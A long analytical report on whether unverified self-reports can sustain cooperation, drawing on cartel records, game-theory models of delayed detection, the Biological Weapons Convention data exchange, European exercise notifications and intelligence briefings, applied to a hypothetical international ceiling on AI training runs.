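Genesove and Mullin found no sign that anyone falsified these figures, although the institute never audited reports of production or deliveries. They suggest that a consistent lie would have been hard to construct, because brokers and customers talked and rivals could estimate production from the raw sugar purchases they observed. This supports the theory, but the evidence is limited because Place's notes cover only January 1929 to July 1930 and could include only the lies that somebody discovered.

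One lie did come out, in reports about contracts. Customers bought sugar at a set price and were supposed to take delivery within 30 days, after sending the refiner instructions on which grades they wanted. The institute wanted to stop refiners from giving favoured customers extra time, so refiners reported which contracts still lacked instructions. In January 1930 the refiners American Sugar Refining and Spreckels admitted that they had counted some contracts with the grocery chain A&P as complete when A&P had sent them dummy instructions that it intended to cancel later.

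A third refiner, National, knew about the practice first-hand because it had refused similar instructions from A&P. It announced that it would stop reporting its own contracts, then resumed a week later on the understanding that everyone would report honestly. National's private knowledge played the same role as B's sales in the example, and the threat to withhold information was apparently enough to prevent further trouble.

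Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, found that some refiners cheated on the agreement and met only limited retaliation. Members used their meetings to determine whether anyone had cheated and to keep innocent actions from being mistaken for cheating. In March 1929, the Californian refiner C&H, which had not yet joined, suspected that eastern refiners had taken sales from it by letting contracts run too long. It threatened to cut its price if its own figures confirmed this. The institute's secretary replied that shared sales statistics would prevent imaginary grievances of this kind.

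He never got those statistics from everyone. American Sugar Refining, which had about a quarter of the market, refused from the start to report its sales, and several others later stopped reporting theirs. The institute tried giving the totals only to refiners that reported, but by May 1930 only four southern firms were still reporting, and the institute gave up. Genesove and Mullin suggest that the largest firms would have revealed more than they learned. As others dropped out, it became easier to infer each remaining firm's sales from the totals. An AI coalition could have the same difficulty with the member with the largest programme.

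The institute also hired outside accountants to audit the sugar that refiners stored in distant markets, and outside investigators to look into the dealings of brokers and warehouses. These checks depended on consent, and one refiner, Godchaux, withdrew its permission because the institute did not know where a competitor, Colonial, was storing sugar and so could not audit Colonial's sugar as well.

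In 1933 the refiners drafted a new code that would have let their board audit any member's books and demand statistics, with loss of a government licence as a possible penalty. The government rejected the code. The draft suggests that five years of exchanging reports had left the refiners wanting more verification. They may also have been taking advantage of a new law that promised government enforcement.

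### Lies in the lysine and citric acid cartels

Five companies ran a worldwide cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, from the early 1990s until 1995, and each had a sales quota. Harrington and Skrzypacz describe how the companies phoned or mailed their sales volumes to an employee of Ajinomoto, the largest member, who compiled monthly scorecards. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs, which gave every company a reason to understate its sales.

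At least two cartel members lied. Cheil, a small producer, later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose employee kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its 1992 quota. An internal memo included an instruction to hide 1,000 tons in its Thai business. These lies are known from Cheil's statement and from company papers, so the evidence does not show that comparing reports exposed them. The cartel was still largely successful, which suggests that an agreement can survive some lying if the lies are small relative to what members gain from cooperating.

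The five largest producers of citric acid ran a similar scheme from 1991 to 1995. They reported monthly sales to an executive at one member, Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. Hoffmann-La Roche added its own figure after seeing the other four, so it could have adjusted its report to fit theirs. A coalition can avoid this by having all members submit their reports before anyone reads them. Companies that oversold had to buy from the others the following year, and production stayed very close to plan. Because this cartel used auditors, its success is poor evidence for relying on reports alone.

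Stronger evidence comes from makers of carbonless paper, who also exchanged sales figures. The European Commission later compared the reported figures with the real ones and found them accurate. Harrington and Skrzypacz list several other cartels that monitored quotas through reported sales, and judge that members generally could not verify the reports. Their information about these cartels comes mostly from the authorities that caught them, so nobody knows how many other cartels collapsed early because members lied.

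More information can hurt a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, show that firms that each keep to a home market can sometimes earn more when they do not see each other's actions and results. Better information also helps a member plan how to cheat. Detailed quarterly figures on each country's computing power could help a coalition spot inconsistencies, but they would also let a potential violator work out how large a secret run it needed to get ahead.

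### How late discovery weakens the threat

Members have to respond to a breach for the threat to work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied pairs of online participants who played companies racing to develop a technology, choosing each round between safe development and faster, riskier development. Players were more likely to choose the risky option after their rival had just done so, and in an analysis of 338 participants this was the most robust predictor of their later choices. The analysis was exploratory and does not establish cause and effect. Players also saw their rival's actual choices, whereas coalition members would often have only a report, perhaps long after the event.

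A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a member earns 3 in each round of cooperation, 5 in each of the *L* rounds before the others discover its cheating, and 1 in each round after they discover it and stop cooperating. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the agreement will last.

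Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 for *L* rounds and 1 from then on, which is worth

(5 × (1 − *d*ᴸ) + *d*ᴸ) / (1 − *d*)

Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᴸ, or

*d*ᴸ ≥ 1/2

The member must therefore value a payoff at the time of discovery at least half as much as the same payoff today. In the last column of the table, the reward for undetected cheating rises from 5 to 9, so *d*ᴸ must be at least 3/4.

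| Rounds until discovery (*L*) | *d* needed if cheating pays 5 | *d* needed if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If rounds are quarterly, 4 rounds take a year and 12 take three years. A government that cares only about its time in office and has a 10% chance of losing office each quarter can't have a *d* higher than 0.90. When cheating yields 5, the threat will keep this government honest if the others discover a breach within a year, but not if they need three years.

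Discovery may also be uncertain. If the others have a chance *q* of discovering the cheating in each round, cooperation requires *d* to be at least 1/(1 + *q*). This minimum is 0.80 when the chance is one in four and 0.92 when it is one in twelve. Even an unreliable comparison of reports can therefore support cooperation if members repeat it often and each comparison brings a new chance of discovering a cheat.

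Reports can also help while members wait for better information. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) examines firms whose true sales figures become public after a delay. After an unexpected swing in market shares, these firms can use unverifiable reports to rebalance their shares, which makes a price war less likely. A coalition might similarly use quarterly reports to settle small misunderstandings about computing power before annual data arrived. The annual data would also give members a reason to report honestly, provided that being caught would still hurt them when the data arrived.

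### When one breach decides the contest

A sugar refiner that gave a secret discount won some extra sales but still had to compete with the other refiners the next month. An AI developer or government might hope that one secret training run would give it a lead its rivals could never close. Its rivals could respond by abandoning the ceiling and starting large runs of their own, but this would no longer hurt the violator much.

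The same calculation can include this possibility. Suppose cheating still pays 5 a round until the others discover it after *L* rounds. By then, the cheat has a chance *w* of having gained a decisive lead. If it has, it earns *W* in every later round, and if it hasn't, it earns 1 as before. Cooperation now requires

*d*ᴸ ≥ 2 / (4 − *w* × (*W* − 1))

If the winner keeps earning 5, a one-in-four chance of a decisive lead raises the required *d* from 0.84 to 0.90 when discovery takes four rounds. If the chance is one in two, the right-hand side equals 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. With a prize of 21 a round, a one-in-ten chance is enough for the same result. Patience can't solve the problem, because a patient violator also values the many rounds in which it would benefit from its lead.

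The reports stop being credible if a member no longer fears retaliation. In the example of the two firms, A reported truthfully because it wanted to avoid a price war. A member that expects to be beyond retaliation has no such reason, and can send whatever report keeps the others waiting. How serious this problem is depends on whether a lead in AI would be permanent, which nobody has established. But a member has a reason to violate the agreement if it merely believes its lead might be permanent, and the others may stop restraining themselves if they suspect it believes this.

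The threat remains useful for smaller breaches. A developer that skips an agreed safety test on one model may save a few weeks, but it will still want its partners' warnings and technical help the following year.

### When those harmed by a breach can notice it

A coalition can discover breaches sooner if the members harmed by them notice. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains why some treaties leave monitoring to the victims of violations while others need inspectors. Victims can monitor with little effort if they feel the effect of a breach and can tell who caused it. The choice of system also depends on whether the victims' governments want to protect them. Dai combines these conditions to identify four monitoring arrangements.

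| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims can't easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments protect the victims** | Victims and their governments monitor, as in trade | A treaty organisation monitors, as with nuclear weapons |
| **Governments don't reliably protect them** | Victims and campaign groups monitor, as in human rights | Campaign groups do much of the monitoring, as with the environment |

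In trade, an exporter that faces a forbidden import barrier loses sales and usually knows which country is responsible. It complains to its government, which can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO also reviews members' trade policies, but the reviews rarely uncover violations. A secret nuclear weapons programme harms other states too, but they usually feel no effect unless the country tests a weapon. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore rely on IAEA inspections. Dai's theory explains which arrangements governments find worth paying for, but does not imply that they catch every breach.

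Some breaches in an AI coalition would resemble trade violations. If a member released a model that the coalition had agreed to withhold, everyone could see the model and who released it. If a member's AI agents attacked a company abroad, the company would probably notice the damage, though it might struggle to trace the source. Members could rely on those affected to do much of the monitoring for such breaches.

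A training run above the ceiling is more like a secret weapons programme. It takes nothing from the other members while it is under way, and they may notice only when the resulting model appears. A shortage of chips or a rival's sudden progress could have several explanations. By Dai's reasoning, a coalition that wants to enforce the ceiling needs central monitoring, because its members cannot easily detect each other's violations.

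People inside a country may know more about its conduct than foreign governments do. Dai notes that the International Labour Organization has one of the best reporting records of any treaty body, receiving over 80% of the reports due in every year outside the Second World War. Worker and employer representatives sit alongside governments on its conference committee, and their independent information discourages governments from misreporting. An AI coalition could similarly invite companies that rent out computing power, as well as engineers, to comment on their government's declaration.

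This would work only if they could speak safely and knew about the run. Dai points out that people who report human rights abuses may attract more abuse, and that governments usually classify their military nuclear work. South Africa kept its nuclear activity largely out of public view for about twenty years, during which it built a bomb and later dismantled its programme.

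## Treaties that relied on declarations

By Dai's reasoning, a treaty against secret weapons programmes needs an organisation to monitor it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons, but it has never had such an organisation. Its 189 members share a secretariat of about four people, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document (2025).

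The Biological Weapons Convention deliberately omits inspections. Britain's draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped it from the final text, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. For fifty years, members have therefore relied on what they tell each other and on their own intelligence, which makes the convention a good test of self-disclosure among strategic rivals.

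### The annual data exchange

In September 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They expanded the exchange in 1991 and last revised the forms in 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April.

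| Form | What a state reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, especially those built to the highest safety standards |
| A, part 2 | Its research programmes for defence against biological weapons |
| B | Disease outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research |
| E | Its laws and regulations |
| F | Its past offensive and defensive programmes |
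| G | Its vaccine factories |

Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, was removed in 2011. A state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on a cover sheet.

According to *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), only 17 states reported in 1987. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, gave newer figures at a meeting in August 2025 (United Nations, 2025, transcript). A record 113 states reported in 2024, but 35 members had still never sent a report. About 65% of the 2025 reports were open only to other governments, and states had published the rest. Publication matters because university researchers and campaign groups could read some of what governments don't.

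Governments seldom read each other's reports. When the unit surveyed about 60 officials at a workshop for national contact points, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% said they hardly did, and only 7% said they read them regularly. The unit can't assess whether the information is valid, because its members haven't given it a mandate to do so. Feakes notes that some states send a general statement instead of the forms, and that cover sheets sometimes disagree with the pages attached to them.

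The sugar refiners could catch each other's misstatements because they studied the figures and knew some of the same customers. In the biological exchange, each state reports mainly on its own laboratories, which other states have seldom seen, and few officials look for contradictions. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, judge that the exchange has not meaningfully increased confidence that members comply. Feakes would say that it was never meant to measure compliance. He told the members that the reports are neither declarations in the legal sense nor a substitute for verification.

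### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the world's largest offensive biological weapons programme, according to *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy, as reflected in the Criminal Code* (2006). Part of the programme operated inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines.

The Soviet government also filed its reports throughout the exchange's first five years. Feakes lists Russia among only nine states that have reported every year since 1987, alongside Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom. Anyone who judged good faith by regular reporting would have ranked the worst violator among the best members.

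None of the Soviet reports disclosed the offensive programme. The early forms made it easy to leave out because they covered laboratories that did permitted work and had no page for past or present offensive programmes. A weapons institute could therefore appear under its real name and address with a false account of its purpose, and confirming that the building existed would not have shown what its staff did.

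Politburo papers show that Soviet leaders knew about the omitted programme. They were discussing it, under the heading "Special Problems", by November 1986, two months after the conference that created the exchange. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes these papers and how the West found out about the programme.

An earlier clue came in 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, American officials suspected a leak, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation calls him the first major defector from the programme. In March 1990 the American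 and British governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme.

Soviet documents published in translation by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Moscow decided to keep hiding its biological weapons program even after Pasechnik had begun to talk. In January 1991, Soviet officials let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The hosts insisted that all the work was defensive, but the visitors left believing that it was not, partly because some of the equipment made little sense for vaccine research. The visitors learned more in days than other governments had learned from four years of reports, although Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for.

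Russian President Boris Yeltsin banned the biological weapons work in April 1992. The newspaper Izvestiya ran a headline saying that the work had been going on "and we were deceived", as recorded in an archive list from CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. Russia also acknowledged an offensive programme that year on the new Form F. In September, an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation", while Russian officials were inviting American and British representatives to tour a suspect site.

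Russia's confession was incomplete. *Re-evaluating Russia's biological weapons policy, as reflected in the Criminal Code* finds that several well-known official statements, read in context, admitted neither an offensive programme nor a breach of the convention. Russia now says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them (NTI, *Russia Biological Overview*). The US State Department (2025) still devotes a section of its annual compliance report to Russia's conduct under the convention.

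Seventeen years, or 68 quarters, passed between the Soviet signature and Pasechnik's defection. By the earlier calculation of how late discovery weakens a threat, a threat delayed that long would deter only a government with a discount factor of at least 0.99, even if cheating gained it just 5 a round. The annual reports did nothing to shorten the delay. In Bayes' rule, the share of violators that send an "all clear" was as high as it could be in the case that mattered most, so the reports should not have changed anyone's estimate.

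### VEREX and the protocol that failed

Besides adding forms, the 1991 review conference appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, reading scientific journals, interviewing staff and taking samples inside laboratories.

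Compliance with the biological weapons convention is hard to verify because the convention bans purposes as well as objects. A state may hold a dangerous microbe or a large fermentation tank if it has a peaceful purpose and the amount fits that purpose. An inspector who finds the tank where the state said it would be has confirmed the declaration, but still has to work out what the tank is for. The experts concluded that no single measure could verify compliance, but that some measures, especially in combination, would strengthen the treaty.

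Their report led the members to begin negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman of the talks circulated a 210-page draft that would have created an international organisation to visit declared facilities regularly and investigate suspicious ones. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it that July, arguing that it would not improve compliance and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

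The Soviet case suggests that American officials undervalued visits to declared laboratories, though they were right that such visits can't reveal undeclared ones. Biopreparat's institutes were large establishments at known locations. They needed to hide the purpose of their work, and the 1991 visitors came to doubt the purpose they were told. Routine visits might have raised the same doubts earlier, but without a defector's guidance the visitors might have accepted the cover story.

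Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In December 2025 the group failed to adopt its final report, according to CBW Events (2025), the reporting service of analyst Richard Guthrie. By February 2026 the delegations agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States wanted it to look only at the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many others wanted a wider scope.

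By the end of August, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of the draft report, including the whole passage on the data exchange. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that two delegations, Russia and Iran, had objected to the draft's general direction, and that the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If it succeeds, the members will have agreed to continue discussing verification, which they last came close to adopting in 2001.

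### Military exercises in Europe

European governments had a similar problem with military exercises, which can serve as cover for an attack because both begin with large numbers of troops moving towards a border. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European state agreed to announce their larger exercises in advance. They strengthened the rules and added inspections in the Stockholm Document of 1986. They strengthened the rules again in the Vienna Document, which they adopted in 1990 and last revised fully in 2011.

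| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States announce land exercises with** | more than 25,000 troops | at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| **Notice** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Foreign observers** | if the host wishes | required from 17,000 troops | required from 13,000 troops |
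| **Inspections** | none | up to three a year in each state | up to three a year in each state, plus visits to check data on military units |

The Soviet military exercise Zapad-81 exposed the weakness of the Helsinki rules. The Soviet Union held the exercise, one of its largest of the Cold War, near the Polish border in September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's communist government. Moscow announced the exercise but left out the number of troops. It later gave a figure of about 100,000, and other estimates run as high as 150,000. In 1984 the American government formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking its Helsinki commitment. Other states could complain about the missing number, but they had no right to inspect the exercise and count the troops themselves.

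Under the 1986 Stockholm Document, a state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The host had to reply within 24 hours and could not refuse. Up to four inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours, inspecting by land, air or both. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987. Four people can't count every soldier in an exercise, but they can usually tell 12,000 troops from 50,000. A government that understated its numbers therefore risked having foreign officers arrive before the troops had gone home.

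Inspections became routine, with states carrying out an average of 90 a year between 1992 and 2012, along with 45 evaluation visits a year to check the figures each state had supplied about its units. Openness improved after Stockholm, but not only because of inspections, since Soviet policy was also changing under Mikhail Gorbachev. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reviews American assessments from 1984 to 2020 and finds that Moscow alternated between periods of aggressive violation and periods when it complied better and accepted more transparency. Inspections may have been as much a result of the better periods as a cause of them.

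When relations worsened again, Russia found ways to stay within the wording of the rules. For Zapad 2017, a joint exercise, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document would have required them to admit observers. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000, and many later Western estimates fell between 40,000 and 70,000. Much of the gap came from what each side counted. The Vienna rules apply to forces that train together under a single command, so a state can present several simultaneous exercises as separate events, each below the threshold. The announced figure could therefore be defensible under the rules and still give a poor idea of how many troops were on the move. Exercises called without warning to the troops are also exempt from the 42-day notice rule, and by 2020 both Russian and Western forces were holding more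 of them near borders.

The procedure failed more openly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian officers inspected forces in Latvia in late 2021, but in January 2022 Russia refused a Latvian inspection of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the coronavirus pandemic. When the Baltic states asked about a joint exercise with Russia in Belarus, the Belarusian government replied that the exercise was too small to report, although NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there.

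On 11 February Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its military activity near the border and in occupied Crimea. The Vienna rules allow 48 hours for a reply, and Russia sent none. It also did not attend the emergency meeting held at Ukraine's request on 15 February, and it invaded nine days later.

Russia's silence in 2022 gave little of the warning that the system was meant to provide. Russia had also left Ukraine's questions unanswered in April 2021 and skipped the meeting that followed, yet it did not invade that spring. Satellite images and intelligence reports of the troops were stronger evidence. Ukraine's request could not force Russia to answer, but it did put the refusal on the record and give other governments a common occasion to object.

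### North Korea's declaration of 1992

A false declaration can be useful when inspectors can test it. North Korea signed its inspection agreement with the IAEA in January 1992 and declared its nuclear material that May. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant where the work had taken place and sent the dust to laboratories abroad. One test relied on radioactive decay. Spent reactor fuel contains a form of plutonium, plutonium-241, which slowly turns into americium-241. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so after *t* years the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

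2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

| Years since separation | Americium-241 per atom of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 |

If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the dust should have been about two years old. The agency instead found signs of at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium North Korea showed the inspectors also did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation.

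North Korea's declaration helped because it was specific. It gave an amount, a date, a number of operations and a source of fuel, so inspectors could ask what traces each would have left. If North Korea had written only that it had done some small experiments in recent years, inspectors would have found it much harder to use the same dust as evidence against it. Soviet reports under the biological exchange also contained many specific facts, such as the names of laboratories, but no inspector had the right to enter one and take a sample.

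Sampling couldn't establish how much plutonium North Korea had made, and the missing amount might have been anywhere from a few grams to enough for a bomb or two. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites that it believed held undeclared waste, based partly on American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verification did not establish the true figure or stop the programme, but it exposed a false statement within about a year. The exchange of declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to expose a far larger Soviet falsehood before the Soviet Union dissolved.

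A letter containing only the statement "no run above the ceiling" is closer to the vague version of North Korea's declaration. If a coalition hopes to add inspectors later, its members should record dates, machines and quantities now, even though nobody can check them yet.

### What declarations are good for

There are better arguments for unchecked declarations than that they show compliance. One is that an official filling in the biological forms has to find out which laboratories the country has and what they do. Feakes counts this overview among the main benefits of reporting. Many officials can't easily get this information. Some told the unit that they had no legal power to demand it from other ministries, and others said they lacked staff. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit ran 55 training events, and the number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. A government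 that doesn't know what its laboratories or AI companies are doing can't honestly promise anything about them.

Reporting also gives governments a contact in other countries. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to name an official who handles the reports and can answer other countries' questions. Nobody has measured how often this prevents a misunderstanding, and it depends on both sides wanting to prevent one. A named contact is most useful in sudden events, such as a nuclear accident, when a foreign ministry needs to know immediately whom to call.

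The third argument is that a declaration leaves a written record. If a state signs a false account, others can prove it lied if the facts come out, whereas a state that kept quiet about a programme can say that nobody asked. Others could use North Korea's figures this way within months. The record for Zapad 2017 was weaker because Russia could defend its number by its own way of counting. To prevent this, drafters should define what counts as one exercise, or one training run, before anyone declares any. But being caught must also have consequences. The Soviet record became provably misleading in 1992, after the government that compiled it was gone, and Russia kept its place in the exchange and went on filing.

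The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among other scholars, drew a more hopeful lesson from treaties in general. They observed that states mostly keep their agreements even though other states seldom punish breaches. They attributed most failures to unclear rules, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and recommended openness, technical help and discussion. The biological exchange supports their point about weak administrations. Many reports seem to be missing because ministries are overworked, and training has helped.

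Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what it means. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a rival district that hasn't. The players make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. She overlooks that orchestras with little time to rehearse choose easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid ones they expect members to keep breaking.

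A fair comparison has to allow for how difficult the treaty is. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, and measure it by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation deters cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. Good compliance with the small cut would therefore be a poor guide to compliance with the large one.

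By this standard, the data exchange is very shallow. In the unit's survey, about half of the officials said that preparing a report took two weeks or more, which inconveniences a ministry but doesn't require the state to sacrifice anything. The rising number of reports shows that more governments are willing to do this much. Notifying other states of a military exercise is a little deeper, since the notifying state gives up some surprise, and Russia stopped cooperating when surprise became valuable to it.

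The ban on biological weapons itself is harder to classify. Guthrie, in CBW Events, credits the convention with a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared. Downs and colleagues would ask how many of its members wanted them in the first place. For most states the ban is shallow, because they would have had no such programme anyway. It was deep for the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons enough to build an industry to make them, and which broke the ban while submitting its reports. A ceiling on training runs would be similarly uneven. Most governments could comply without changing their plans, so their punctual declarations would be no evidence about the two or three members with the chips and the motive to exceed it.

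## Confidential briefings between allied governments

Allied governments read each other's intelligence briefings closely, unlike the reports that states exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention, which few officials read. But they often have to accept or reject a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Most of these briefings concern an adversary or a shared danger, so they are more useful for studying trust in a sender that withholds its evidence than for judging whether a government would admit a breach of its own.

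### Who learns what

A government that gives a briefing chooses who receives it and how much they see. The recipients may be a few ministers, an allied agency or a company that has to fix something. The government may state only its conclusion or add a photograph or part of an intercepted call, but it will rarely name the person who supplied the information. Recipients usually accept what intelligence services call the third-party rule, which bars them from passing the material on without the sender's permission. In December 2026 Matthew Prince, head of the internet security company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing about a threat to encryption. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that he called the matter urgent and said he couldn't yet give all the details.

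Senders hold back evidence because it can reveal how they got it. A target that learns of an intercepted call can change phones, and one that identifies an informer can imprison or kill him. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls this harm an adaptation cost. The cost is small if the target can't respond or already knows how the sender is watching it.

Recipients may still believe the conclusion because they share the sender's interests, because the sender has been right before, or because they have some evidence of their own. These reasons can conflict. Recipients often have no satellites or informers to settle the question in time.

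### Credible in private, or only in public

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) how the choice of audience can affect whether a statement is credible. In their model, a speaker knows which of two situations is real and talks to two listeners, who each want to act on the truth. The speaker's total gain is the sum of its gains from each listener.

Suppose a government knows whether a hostile state is about to attack. The numbers below are invented and show how much the government gains when listeners believe the truth instead of the opposite lie. If a number is negative, the government would rather lie. Listeners can rely on its word only if neither number in the row is negative.

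| Listeners | Attack coming | No attack coming | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| The government's own voters | 1 | −2 | No |
| The ally and the voters together | 4 | −1 | No |
| An ally it wants to arm | 3 | −1 | No |
| An ally it wants to restrain | −1 | 3 | No |
| Both of these allies together | 2 | 2 | Yes |

In the top half of the table, the government wants a larger defence budget, so it would warn its voters of an attack even if none were coming. The ally can believe a private briefing but not a public speech, because the speech is also aimed at the voters. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

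In the bottom half, the government would exaggerate the danger to one ally and play it down to the other. Both allies can trust a statement made to them together, even though neither could trust one made privately, because a lie that helps the government with one ally hurts it more with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They also show that a speaker who would be credible to each listener in private is credible to both in public, because if the speaker gains nothing by lying to either one alone, it gains nothing by lying to both together.

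Governments speak about the same subject in private and in public, and their listeners sometimes compare what they were told. The third-party rule, which bars a recipient from passing on intelligence without the originator's consent, makes such comparisons harder. It protects sources, but it also helps a government hide that it has told two allies different things.

### Missiles in Cuba

On 22 October 1962, hours before President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, his envoy Dean Acheson briefed President de Gaulle in Paris. Acheson had brought aerial photographs, but by Acheson's account, de Gaulle accepted the claim before looking at them, saying that a great nation would not act if it doubted its evidence. He then studied the pictures with interest.

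The American record gave de Gaulle little reason for such confidence. In May 1960 Washington claimed that a spy plane shot down over the Soviet Union was studying the weather, and the scandal wrecked a summit that de Gaulle was hosting. In April 1961 the American ambassador to the United Nations denied his country's part in an attack on Cuba, using a misleading photograph that his own government had supplied. The reason de Gaulle gave for his confidence was that Kennedy was about to impose a naval blockade. Because the blockade risked war with the Soviet Union, it signaled that the Americans believed their own claim. The photographs helped show that the claim was true, which the blockade could not do.

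Other allies saw similar evidence. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, received his own briefing that day and still suggested that neutral countries send inspectors to Cuba, which annoyed the US government.

De Gaulle was right to trust the Americans on the main point, that there were missiles in Cuba, but their account was incomplete. They thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island when there were about 42,000, and they did not know that these troops already had short-range nuclear warheads. De Gaulle could not have learned this from the Americans or their photographs.

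Kennedy also published the evidence, which won wide support but had a drawback. In a March 1963 memo quoted by Carnegie and Carson, American intelligence warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

### Curveball

An ally acting in good faith can still pass on someone else's lie. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, later known by the code name Curveball, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let American officers question him.

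In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the American defence agency had distributed almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency saw itself as a channel for German information and made no serious attempt to check whether he was reliable. CIA analysts were impressed by how detailed and technically plausible his story was, and it fitted what they already believed about Iraq.

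There were several warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. An American official who met him in May 2000 for a medical test doubted him afterwards. In autumn 2002 a German officer told a senior CIA official that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the agency's leaders later said they did not remember hearing this. Satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball had said the mobile factories drove in and out, and analysts suggested that Iraq might have built it to deceive them.

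When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four human sources on mobile biological facilities. Curveball had supplied most of the detail. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another of the four a fabricator in May 2002, but it had not withdrawn his reporting, and the warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. American officers first questioned Curveball in 2004, a year after the invasion, and the CIA then withdrew his reports. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

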